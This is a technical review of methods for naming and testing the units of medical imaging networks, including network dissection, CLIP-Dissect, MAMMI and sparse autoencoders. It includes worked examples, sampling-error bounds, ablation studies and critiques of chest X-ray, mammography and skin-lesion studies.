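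The average slope measures a unit's contribution to the output better than the slope at its final activation does. Suppose the severity score rises by 1 each time the activation rises by 1, stops rising once the activation reaches 2, and the unit's activation is 10. The slope at 10 is zero, which suggests that the unit doesn't matter. The average slope between 0 and 10 is 0.2, and 10 × 0.2 = 2, which is the amount the unit added to the score. The activation alone would also be misleading, since a strongly active unit may have almost no effect on the output.

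In the published examples, all X-rays of severe Covid-19, the top unit was named "consolidation". This makes medical sense, but there are few examples. Step 3 also discards the sign of each contribution, so a consolidation unit that lowered the severity score would rank as high as one that raised it, and the explanation would look the same.

#### When the masks run out

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, dissected three networks that outline brain tumours in magnetic resonance scans. They found units that matched the whole tumour, its core and the swelling around it. These units are unsurprising, because the networks were trained to predict the dataset's masks for those regions. Another unit seemed to cover the brain's white and grey matter. It would be more informative, since no training label covered that tissue, but the dataset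 had no mask to check it against, so the researchers named it by eye.

They also adjusted the procedure in ways that favour a match. They kept the top 1% of activations instead of 0.5% because this gave the best results, both by eye and against the available masks. They then removed scattered pixels from each unit's active region and kept only the largest connected piece inside the brain. A unit that responded to the tumour and to several spots elsewhere could therefore appear to respond only to the tumour. The images probably show what each unit responds to most, but they aren't good evidence that it responds to nothing else.

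### Names from a vision-language model

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for both masks and readers. It uses CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when a caption belongs to an image. The similarity between the lists measures how well any text fits any image. CLIP-Dissect takes a set of unlabelled images and a list of possible names, and works in three steps.

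1. Use CLIP to score every image x_i against every name t_j. The scores form a table P, with P_ij = I_i · T_j, where I_i and T_j are the two lists of numbers.
2. Run the same images through the network under study, and average each unit's activation map to one number per image.
3. Give each unit the name whose column in the table best fits the unit's activations.

There are several ways to measure the fit in step 3, and the choice matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested four on the output units of an image classifier, whose correct names are known. Ordinary cosine similarity chose the right class name for 10% of the units on average, and a measure called SoftWPMI chose it for 77%. In outline, its score for name t and unit k is

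score(t, k) = log p(t | B_k) − log p(t)

where B_k is the set of images that activate the unit most. The first term is high if CLIP considers the name likely for all of these images. The second subtracts the name's average likelihood over the top images of every unit in the layer, so that a word which fits everything gets no credit. ("Soft" means that images count a little less the lower they rank, and that images below the top 100 don't count.)

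Suppose a unit has two top X-rays, and for each one CLIP gives "lung" a probability of 0.6 and "effusion" (fluid around the lung) 0.3. The joint probabilities are 0.36 for "lung" and 0.09 for "effusion". But if the joint probability of "lung" also averages 0.36 for the other units, its score is log(0.36/0.36) = 0. If that of "effusion" averages 0.0025, its score is log(0.09/0.0025), or about 3.6, so the unit gets the more informative name, "effusion".

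CLIP-Dissect named the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while network dissection took more than four hours. In one test that gave both methods the same list of names, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58% of a scene classifier's output units, compared with 44% for network dissection. Raters also judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 random hidden-layer units and found about two thirds of them a good match.

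Step 2 discards the location of the response, which is probably the most serious weakness for medical images. Zech and colleagues noted that chest tubes are common in the NIH's X-rays of pneumothorax. If a unit responded to the tubes, nearly all of its top images would show a pneumothorax, and CLIP-Dissect could easily name it "pneumothorax". That name would badly mislead a developer looking for shortcuts. Network dissection would compare the unit's active region with a mask of the tube, if one existed, and name the unit correctly.

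CLIP-Dissect can also give a unit a name that none of the images show. With a set of small photographs that contained no dogs, it still identified the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units, apparently because CLIP placed other pictures closer to some breeds than to others. This is useful when the image collection has gaps, but it means a unit can be named after something no one has seen it respond to. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which also measures how much names vary by chance, compared the two methods on one network and found that CLIP-Dissect tends to assign more abstract concepts.

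Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method works only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well. Ordinary CLIP was trained on few medical images, so a medical version needs a different model and word list.

### Report nouns and the class-name test

In *Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain* (2024), Kim, Ahn and Kim adapted a general method for naming units to chest X-rays and called the result MAMMI. The general method comes from *WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024). MAMMI uses MedCLIP as its vision-language model and takes its names from the 1,361 nouns found in a large collection of chest X-ray reports.

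MAMMI also changes how many images represent each unit. A fixed number is a problem when diseases differ in frequency. If only a few X-rays in the set show a hernia, the top 40 images of a hernia unit will mostly show something else. MAMMI instead keeps every image above a threshold that depends on the unit's own range:

T = max − (1 − α) · (max − min)

With α = 0.93, if a unit's activations run from 0 to 10, the method keeps all images that activate it above 9.3, however many there are. For each noun, it then subtracts each image's similarity to a neutral phrase from its similarity to the noun, averages the results, and keeps the nouns that score within 5% of the best.

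Kim and colleagues tested the names on a network trained on the NIH X-rays, which has 14 output units, one for each disease. They measured how similar the chosen name was to the disease's name, and the share of units for which the two matched (the hit rate). MAMMI's hit rate was 0.286, or 4 of the 14 units. They also tested adapted versions of CLIP-Dissect and of FALCON, a method that names units from captions similar to their top images.

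| Method | Possible names | Similarity to the disease name | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMMI | 1,361 nouns from X-ray reports | 0.529 | 4 of 14 |
| MAMMI | 20,000 common English words | 0.105 | 0 of 14 |
| MAMMI | 80,000 nouns from a dictionary | 0.154 | 0 of 14 |
| FALCON | X-ray reports | 0.242 | 4 of 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1,361 nouns from X-ray reports | 0.370 | 1 of 14 |
| Masks, as in Khakzar and colleagues | Concepts with masks or boxes | 0.255 | 0 of 14 |

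Scores on a test like this can depend as much on the list of names as on the method. The clearest evidence is from Oikarinen and Weng, who replaced 20,000 English words with the 1,000 class names of the network under study. The same similarity measure rose from 0.526 to 0.975, with no change to the network, images or method. A method can only choose a class name that is on its list, and it will do so more often if the list has few other plausible words. Nouns from chest X-ray reports are close to ideal in both respects.

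That can't fully explain MAMMI's lead. The mask method had no hits even though its list included disease names from the NIH dataset. MAMMI also had no hits with a general dictionary of nouns, which should contain "pneumonia" and "hernia". So the list has to include the class names, but including them isn't enough to produce hits.

The mask method was also at a disadvantage because it compares regions, while an output unit gives a single number for the whole image. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they obtained a region for such a unit. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well masks work in the convolutional layers for which Bau and colleagues designed them. With 14 units, the hit rates are also very uncertain, and FALCON's equals MAMMI's. The choice of vision-language model seems to matter more than the refinements. Replacing MedCLIP with another medical model, MedKLIP, reduced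 the similarity from 0.529 to 0.178, while going back to a fixed number of images reduced it only to 0.511.

Developers want to know whether MAMMI names hidden units correctly, and Kim and colleagues offer two examples. For an X-ray with consolidation, they picked the hidden unit that contributed most to the correct prediction. MAMMI named it "consolidation", while CLIP-Dissect chose "reticular" and the mask method chose "cardiomediastinum". They did the same for atelectasis. In both cases they treated the disease in the image as the correct name for the unit. But a unit can help to predict a disease by responding to something that accompanies it, such as a tube, and then the correct name would be "tube".

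### What fine-tuning gains and loses

In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to mammography, using Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model trained on mammograms and their reports. (The first author is not the Salahuddin of the 2021 review.) With two radiologists, they compiled a list of 763 concepts, 369 related to mammography and 394 everyday words for comparison. They count a concept as captured by a layer if its similarity to a unit is at least the average over all units and concepts in that layer, which is a fairly lenient threshold.

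By this measure, Mammo-CLIP's own image network captured 298 concepts, 240 of them from mammography. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 54 mammography concepts were clearly missing. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, so their absence is reassuring. Another six concern architectural distortion, and their absence is a real gap because distortion can be a subtle sign of cancer. In the study by Wu and colleagues, human readers did find a unit for architectural distortion in one of the networks.

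Salahuddin and colleagues then fine-tuned the image network for separate tasks and looked at which concepts it gained or lost.

- The network fine-tuned to detect masses captured about as many mass concepts as before.
- The one fine-tuned to grade breast density captured slightly fewer density concepts in its middle and last layers.
- The one fine-tuned to detect suspicious calcifications captured more calcification concepts. In the last layer, it had seven for the shape and pattern of calcifications, against four before.

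The new calcification concepts were mostly benign types, such as "eggshell", "rim-like" and "skin" calcification. The network no longer captured "amorphous calcification", which can be a sign of cancer. This is odd because the network was trained to find suspicious calcifications and did so with an AUC of 0.975. The radiologists point out that benign calcifications sometimes look larger and denser than malignant ones, which may make them easier to detect. Learning to recognise benign calcifications would also help a network rule them out.

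The scoring may account for some of the change. When Salahuddin and colleagues compare two networks, they use the higher of the two averages as the threshold for both. The fine-tuned networks had higher averages, so their averages set the threshold for the original network too. This could inflate the gain in calcification concepts. It also makes the small loss in density concepts more credible, because the loss appeared even though the threshold favoured the fine-tuned network.

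The names are also less precise than they look. One unit's top five names all contained the word "calcification". A radiologist confirmed three of them in the unit's top images but didn't find "secretory calcification". The fifth, "stable calcification", can't be judged from a single mammogram because it means no change since an earlier one. Another unit was named "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms can't show. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the model responds only to the keyword, not to the rest of the phrase. If so, the difference between "eggshell" and "amorphous" calcification may mean little, and so may the account of what fine-tuning gained and lost.

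The implant unit is presented as an example of specialisation because four of its top five images show implants. However, half of the 84 images in that test show implants. Five images chosen at random would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time, and the last layer has hundreds of units to choose from. Four of the unit's top five names also mention implants, which adds some support, but the names depend on the same 84 images.

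The design is also circular, because in the main experiment Mammo-CLIP is both the network under study and the model that supplies the names. The comparison network was trained on everyday photographs, and its names came from a different pair of image and text models, which had never learned to match mammograms with reports. Salahuddin and colleagues conclude that training on mammograms produces more mammography concepts, but their comparison changes both the network and the source of names.

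An experiment in their appendix shows how much the source of names matters. They used ordinary CLIP to name the units of both networks from a set of photographs of dogs and everyday objects. The network trained on photographs now captured more mammography concepts than the one trained on mammograms. The set contained no mammograms, so those names can't describe anything the units had responded to.

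### Newer ways to choose a name

One recent improvement addresses the chest-tube problem, where a name describes something that merely appears alongside the unit's real concept. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, pair each of a unit's top images with the most similar image that the unit hardly responds to. They then remove what the two have in common:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ · ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ · φ(x⁻)

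Here φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) are CLIP's embeddings of the two images, scaled to length 1. The angle brackets denote the inner product, and γ sets how much to remove. In one test on photographs, older methods named a unit "spider" because almost all of its top images showed a spider. The paired images had spiders and insects but no webs, and the new method correctly chose "spider web". For a chest-tube unit, the useful pairs would be X-rays of pneumothorax without a tube, so the image collection has to include untreated patients.

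The medical test was less successful. The team named 64 features of a skin-lesion model, using a sparse autoencoder to obtain features more specific than ordinary units. GPT-5.2 proposed the names from the images, and a second skin model rated how well each name fitted each image. The score was the correlation between this rating and the feature's activation. With γ = 0.5, the new method reached 0.253, against 0.229 for CLIP-Dissect with the same proposals. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.022, so the difference could be due to chance. Even at 0.253, a name accounts for only around 6% of the variation in a feature's activation.

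With γ = 1, the method did worse than CLIP-Dissect. The model represented the paired skin images almost identically, with an average similarity of 0.96. Removing what two such images share leaves a vector only about 0.28 times its original length and discards much of the useful information. Medical images of one type tend to look alike, so this problem will probably occur elsewhere. The method did help in individual cases. For one feature, several older methods assigned the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken, while the new one assigned "longitudinal nail streaks".

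In *MedConcept*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) checked their names against radiologists' reports, as DeepMiner had done, but one concept at a time. They named the features of a model for abdominal CT scans using terms from a medical database that they expanded with ChatGPT. For each scan, they used MedGemma to classify the 25 most active concepts as supported by the report, contradicted or unsupported by it, or uncertain. In a typical scan, the report supported about a third of these concepts on one dataset and fewer than a tenth on the other, where more than 80% were contradicted or unsupported.

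Haque and colleagues attribute much of this to the reports, which often leave out normal and minor findings. This is plausible because the dataset with the worse result has a different style of report. But these omissions also mean the test can't distinguish a wrong name from a correct finding that nobody wrote down. Haque and colleagues don't report how often the same concepts would match another patient's report, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from words that fit almost any abdominal scan.

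*MedSAE* (2025) argues that a robust medical word list is too hard to build, and instead uses MedGemma to summarise the images that activate each feature. *RadPRISM* (2026) chooses the concepts before training, so its features don't need to be named afterwards. Clinicians draw up a list of concepts, a language model extracts the passages about each one from radiology reports, and training ties each concept to its own part of the image representation. In a reader study, the system's first three results included a correct description 78% of the time, averaged over concepts.

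## How to test whether a unit's name can be trusted

A unit's name may depend on which images happened to be in the probing dataset, or the unit may really match the concept but have no effect on the diagnosis. Some tests of a name reuse the images and activations from the dissection, while others require changing the network or collecting new images.

### Sampling error

The IoU of a unit and a concept is an estimate, so another thousand X-rays from the same hospital would give a different figure. With few images, the difference can be large enough to change the unit's name. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, derives limits on this error by treating naming as the inverse of training. Training searches for a network that matches fixed labels, while naming searches a list for the concept that matches a fixed unit.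 Both pick whatever scores best on a limited sample, so the same statistical theory applies.

The argument has three steps.

1. Take one concept and a score that is a simple share, such as the share of N independent images on which the unit and the label agree. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured share is off by more than r to δ = 2e^(−2Nr²). Solving for r gives r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).
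2. For a list of |C| concepts, replace δ with δ/|C|. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score on the list is then within r of its true value.
3. The name with the highest measured score has a true score at most 2r below that of the best name on the list, because the winner's score may be r too high and the best name's r too low.

The size of r depends on how the method measures the match. For example, suppose there are 10,000 X-rays and 14 possible names, and δ is 0.05. A disease appears in 100 of the X-rays. The unit fires (exceeds its threshold) in 500, including 50 that show the disease.

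| Measure | What it measures | r for one concept | r in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all N images on which unit and label agree | √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) | 0.018 |
| AUROC (the AUC of the first section) | How well the unit ranks images with the concept above the rest | √(ln(2/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)N), where ρ is the share of images with the concept | 0.18 |
| IoU | Among images where the unit fires or the concept is present, the share with both | √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of such images | 0.076 |

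Accuracy has the smallest error but is a poor measure for rare findings, because a unit that never fired would agree with the label on 99% of these X-rays. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two sanity checks, which test whether a measure responds to missing or extra concept labels. AUROC and recall are among the measures that fail. Suppose a unit ranks all 100 diseased X-rays above the other 9,900, and someone then deletes half of the disease labels. The AUROC only falls from 1 to about 0.997, because the 50 mislabelled images are a small fraction of the 9,950 now labelled negative. The IoU of a unit that fires on exactly those 100 diseased X-rays falls from 1 to 0.5.

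For IoU, with δ = 0.05, the full formula is

r = √(ln(2|C| / 0.05) / 2n)

With 14 concepts and 60 images, r is about 0.23. A unit with a measured IoU of 0.10 could then have a true IoU anywhere from 0 to 0.33, so the measurement is of very little use in judging whether the unit passes the usual threshold of 0.04. Reducing r to 0.04 takes about 1,980 images, or about 3,230 with the 763 concepts in the mammography list used in the study by Salahuddin and colleagues. The longer list needs relatively few extra images because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Even with that many images, the chosen name is only guaranteed to score within 0.08 of the best one.

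These are worst-case figures. If the true IoU is 0.04, the ordinary standard error with n = 60 is about 0.025, which is much less than 0.23 but still more than half the value being measured.

Here, n is the number of images in which the unit fires, the concept is present, or both. Yan and colleagues define the terms that make up n as fractions of the dataset where they list the formulas, but they can't mean this, because a fraction of 0.05 would give an r of about 6 for a score that can't exceed 1. Their appendix works through the formula for recall with a count of images and says the derivation for IoU is similar.

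#### Why pixels are different

The bound assumes that the images are independent and that each gives one value per unit. But network dissection counts pixels, and pixels in the same X-ray aren't independent. On a 7 × 7 activation map enlarged to 224 × 224, one cell covers 1,024 pixels, so a thousand active pixels may come from a single activation.

Suppose the unit and the concept together cover 1,000 pixels in each of 60 X-rays. Setting n to 60,000 would give an r of 0.007, which is far too precise for 60 X-rays. Setting n to 60 isn't strictly correct either, because a pixel-based IoU gives more weight to images with large regions, so one big effusion can outweigh dozens of small ones. The image-level bound is therefore only a rough guide to how many images a dissection needs. X-rays of the same patient also aren't independent, so it would be sensible to count patients rather than X-rays.

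### Stability of the name

A simpler check is to repeat the naming on slightly different data. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, which draws images at random from the probing dataset, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. They name the unit on 100 such sets and count how often each name comes up. They then report a set of candidate names instead of one, starting with the most frequent and adding names until the set accounts for a chosen share of the runs, such as 95 out of 100.

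Repeating this takes little extra computation because the network has to process each image only once. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time.

The results varied a great deal between networks:

| Network | Average share of runs won by the top name: network dissection | The same: CLIP-Dissect | Average number of names needed to cover 90% of runs: network dissection | The same: CLIP-Dissect |
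|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that network dissection is more stable than CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of the response. That can't be the whole explanation, since network dissection was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt. The most common name for a ConvNeXt unit came up in barely a quarter of the runs, so giving the unit a single name would be close to arbitrary.

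A stable name can still be wrong, since a method that named every unit "lung" would be perfectly stable. The paper proves a lower bound on the chance that the candidate set contains the right name, but the proof assumes that this name is on the list and beats every other name by some margin. With 14 names and a margin of 0.02 in IoU, keeping the chance of error in a single run below 5% takes about 31,600 images. The proof also treats the runs as independent, but they all draw on one dataset, so they will tend to be wrong together if it is unrepresentative.

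A larger dataset would not settle what the unit responds to either. Yan and colleagues give the example of a unit named "lung opacity" that actually responds to a hospital's markings. If opacities and markings occur together in the population the images come from, the unit will have a high image-level IoU with "opacity" however many images the researchers collect. Outlines of the opacities might reveal the mismatch. The paper calls a name faithful when it matches the unit's activations, which is a weaker requirement than matching what the diagnosis depended on.

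### Removing and forcing units

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* calls for experiments that remove units to test whether they play the role their names suggest. Bau and colleagues ran such experiments in 2020 on their VGG-16 scene classifier. They forced chosen units in the last convolutional layer to output zero, without otherwise changing or retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell one type of scene from all the others.

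The four units whose removal most reduced the network's accuracy on "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four, out of 512, reduced the balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept the top 20 and removed the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy, but its accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%.

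The pattern held for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The team ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate images, so the selection didn't inflate the result.

This shows that a few units carry most of the information about a given scene, and the names of the ski resort units make sense. But the researchers chose the units for their importance and looked at the names afterwards. A stricter test would be to choose units by name and predict what will change.

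The researchers also tested units in a second network, which generates pictures of churches. They removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree", and the area covered by trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. The researchers also set 20 "door" units to a high value at chosen positions. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in trees or in the sky. The door units therefore help to produce doors, but their effect depends on what surrounds the chosen position.

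The equivalent test for a chest X-ray network would be to remove all the units named "consolidation". If the name is right, the predicted probability of consolidation should fall more than the probabilities of unrelated diseases, and more than it does after removing the same number of randomly chosen units.

Removing a unit and measuring the change in the predicted probability is not a conclusive test of its name. If removing one unit has no effect, other units may carry the same information, so it's better to remove them as a group. If the probability falls, the unit affects the prediction, but its name may still be wrong. Removing a unit that responds to chest tubes could lower the pneumothorax prediction, just as removing a genuine pneumothorax unit would. Telling the two apart requires changing the image, for example by erasing the tube, and checking whether the unit still responds.

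The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its output. Experimenters usually set the output to zero, but they can also fix it at its average. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that using the average harmed performance more. This may be because zero is a common value after ReLU and usually means that the unit's feature is absent, while a constant average resembles a weak detection in every image.

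### Do selective units matter?

The same paper started a dispute about whether units with a clear preference are worth studying. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

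They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss increased. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no correlation. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining networks through their most selective units may be misleading. They added that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow, so the result might not extend to the concepts that dissection uses.

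Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is the wrong thing to measure. They took an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class.

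Selectivity predicted this largest drop well, and a unit's IoU with its best concept predicted it less well. The weaker link with IoU is a little disappointing for dissection, but it arises because a concept such as "bed" helps with several scenes, which spreads the damage over more classes. Picking the worst of 365 classes after the fact also exaggerates the effect of a single unit. The group experiment is more convincing. Removing the ten most informative units for a class reduced its accuracy by more than 40% on average, while removing a random set had a negligible effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units were important to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

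Studies of medical networks should report the effect of removing a unit on each disease separately. An average AUC over 14 diseases would hide less than an average over 365 scenes, but it could still hide the loss of the network's ability to detect a rare finding.

#### Training networks without selective units

Removing a unit shows only what happens to a network that was trained with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective units. They added the units' average selectivity to the training loss, with a weight that could reward or penalise it. Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of one network by more than 2%. In another, it cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made networks worse. The penalty didn't seem to just move selectivity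 into mixtures of units, as a rotation would.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests, based on these results, that class selectivity in single units may be misleading. That's a fair warning against assuming that a network must work through nameable units, but it isn't a reason to ignore such units in a network that has them. An engineer checking a finished product needs to know how that network works, even if a different one might have worked without them.

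Later work found that the importance of class-selective units depends on the layer and the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed ResNet-50 networks through training. Selective units appeared in all layers within the first few passes through the data, then became much less common in the early and middle layers. Penalising selectivity from the start harmed the network, but starting the penalty after five passes made little difference. In the early and middle layers, removing random units always did more damage than removing selective ones. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage throughout training.

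This finding is moderately encouraging for dissection, which usually examines the last convolutional layer. It seems to conflict with the finding by Morcos and colleagues that selectivity made no difference in later layers. But Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time in that test, while Ranadive and colleagues removed more and more of them, which would reveal units that can substitute for one another.

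### Controls

Control experiments test whether the method produces equally good names when it shouldn't, for example when dissecting an untrained network with random parameters. If the untrained network has nearly as many "consolidation" detectors as the trained one, the names reflect the shape of the masks or the brightness of the images, not anything the network learned.

Another test is to repeat the naming with a second set of labelled images. When Ramaswamy and colleagues did this, about half of the units received very different names. They ran the same comparison on concept vectors, which represent a concept as a direction across all the units in a layer. For 32 concepts, the vectors from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet the vectors recognised their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85. Good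 recognition on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses that direction to represent the concept.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked whether the concepts were easier to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn from a network's features than "bathroom". It would be odd for a network to recognise bathrooms by first detecting objects that are harder to learn. The same check is worth running when the concepts are subtle medical signs.

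In medicine, the second dataset should come from a different hospital. If a unit matches "pneumonia" at the hospital that supplied most of the pneumonia cases in training, but not at another hospital, it may be responding to a local marking or to the way the first hospital takes its X-rays. The comparison is expensive because it needs outlines from both hospitals, ideally drawn by the same readers.

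#### A melanoma model with plausible explanations

*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, an Oxford thesis (Nicolson, 2024), shows how an explanation can look medically sensible but fail its controls. Nicolson tested concept vectors rather than single units, using a ResNet-50 that classified skin lesions as melanoma or benign with an AUC of 0.91. Many of the same problems can affect unit names.

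To make a concept vector, software records a layer's activations for images with and without the concept, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector points from the side without the concept to the side with it. A second step, called TCAV, calculates the share of melanoma images for which a small step along the vector would raise the melanoma score. It then compares this share with the shares for vectors made from random images.

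The concepts were signs that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular streaks, and three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the photograph. The TCAV scores for the medical signs looked reassuring because irregular and atypical signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers.

The vectors behind these scores were poor at detecting their concepts. When the "without" group was made up of random images, as is usual, the classifiers for the medical signs were right only 50% to 65% of the time, and guessing gives 50%. Many of the random images probably contained the sign. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when experts had labelled the images in that group as lacking the sign. The TCAV scores looked much the same in both cases, so a vector that barely detected its concept could still produce a convincing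 explanation.

The better classifiers then failed another check. Regular and irregular blood vessel patterns are opposites, so their vectors should point in different directions. But each was the other's closest match, with a similarity of 0.11. The vector for regular vessels had a similarity of zero or less with every other sign. Nicolson suspects this happened because the two concepts shared the same "without" images, and concludes that neither set of medical vectors supports a meaningful explanation.

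The ruler's score in one layer suggested that a ruler made a melanoma prediction more likely, but its score in a later layer suggested the opposite. The two classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either layer. A developer who tested only one layer could have reported a clear answer and missed the contradiction.

The thesis also includes an experiment in which the right answer is known. Nicolson trained a network on drawings of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. The explanation for the class "striped triangles" gave high scores to stripes, triangles and red. But the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, whatever their colour, so it probably wasn't using red. The concept vector for red also partly represented triangles. Medical signs that tend to occur together could easily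 cause the same confusion.

### What the medical studies tested

The medical dissection studies ran some of these tests, but their main aim was to name units. Khakzar and colleagues compared their Covid-19 networks with the same networks before training on Covid-19 severity. The trained versions had more concept detectors, which is evidence that the training added them. But the starting networks had already learned from photographs or other chest X-rays, so the comparison doesn't show how many detectors an untrained network would have.

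They also used two sets of annotations, but combined them into one list of concepts instead of checking one against the other. Their semantic attribution estimates how much a unit contributed to a prediction, which a name alone doesn't show. They report no error bounds and no experiments in which they removed units.

In the mammography study, Wu and colleagues showed expert readers images from a validation set, so that units were not named from images the network had trained on. Kim and colleagues tried several word lists for chest X-rays, and Salahuddin and colleagues tried a second network and a set of non-medical photographs. Both groups' checks revealed serious weaknesses in the names.

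Natekar and colleagues suggest that their brain tumour networks may take human-like steps to find a tumour, because different units seem to specialise in different regions. But matching units to regions can't establish how the networks reach their output. A direct test would be to remove the units for the tumour's core and see whether the network still outlines the swelling around it.

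## Splitting mixed units with sparse autoencoders

Naming and removing single units works poorly when a unit is polysemantic. If a unit responds to both pacemakers and enlarged hearts, neither name is right, and removing it affects both concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a layer's output as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one image. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept.

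### Why one unit carries several concepts

The usual explanation is superposition, which Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) describe in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* as a combination of two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, and this direction need not line up with any unit. The second is that a layer with n units represents far more than n concepts. At most n directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the directions have to overlap, and each unit takes part in several concepts. The network can work despite this overlap because any one image contains only a few of the concepts the network can recognise.

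It isn't certain that medical networks work this way. *MedSAE* tested part of the idea on MedCLIP by putting two chest X-rays on one canvas and checking whether the output was a weighted sum of the outputs for the separate X-rays. The fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, but the weights varied a lot between pairs. Chest X-rays look much alike, so the similarity might have been fairly high even if the idea were wrong.

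### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder

Let x be the layer's output, a list of n numbers. The encoder turns it into m features, where m is often 8 to 64 times n, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i |z_i|

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt output is from the original. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which favours using only a few of them. Neither term uses labels, so somebody has to name the features afterwards.

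Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and represents three concepts:

| Concept | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Enlarged heart | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Pleural effusion | 0 | −1 |

Unit B rises equally for pacemakers and enlarged hearts, so its top images would show a mixture. Now take an autoencoder with three features that have these directions. The encoder multiplies the layer's output by each direction and sets negative results to zero. An X-ray with a pacemaker at strength 5 gives the output (4, 3), and the features are

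- pacemaker: 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5
- enlarged heart: −0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, which becomes 0
- effusion: −1 × 3 = −3, which becomes 0

The decoder returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), so two mixed units have become three clean features with no loss.

The method depends on few concepts being present at once. If the X-ray also shows an effusion at strength 5, the output is (4, −2) and the features are 2, 0 and 2, so the correct two are active but much too weak. If all three concepts are present at strength 5, the output is (0, 1) and the effusion feature is zero even though the effusion is present.

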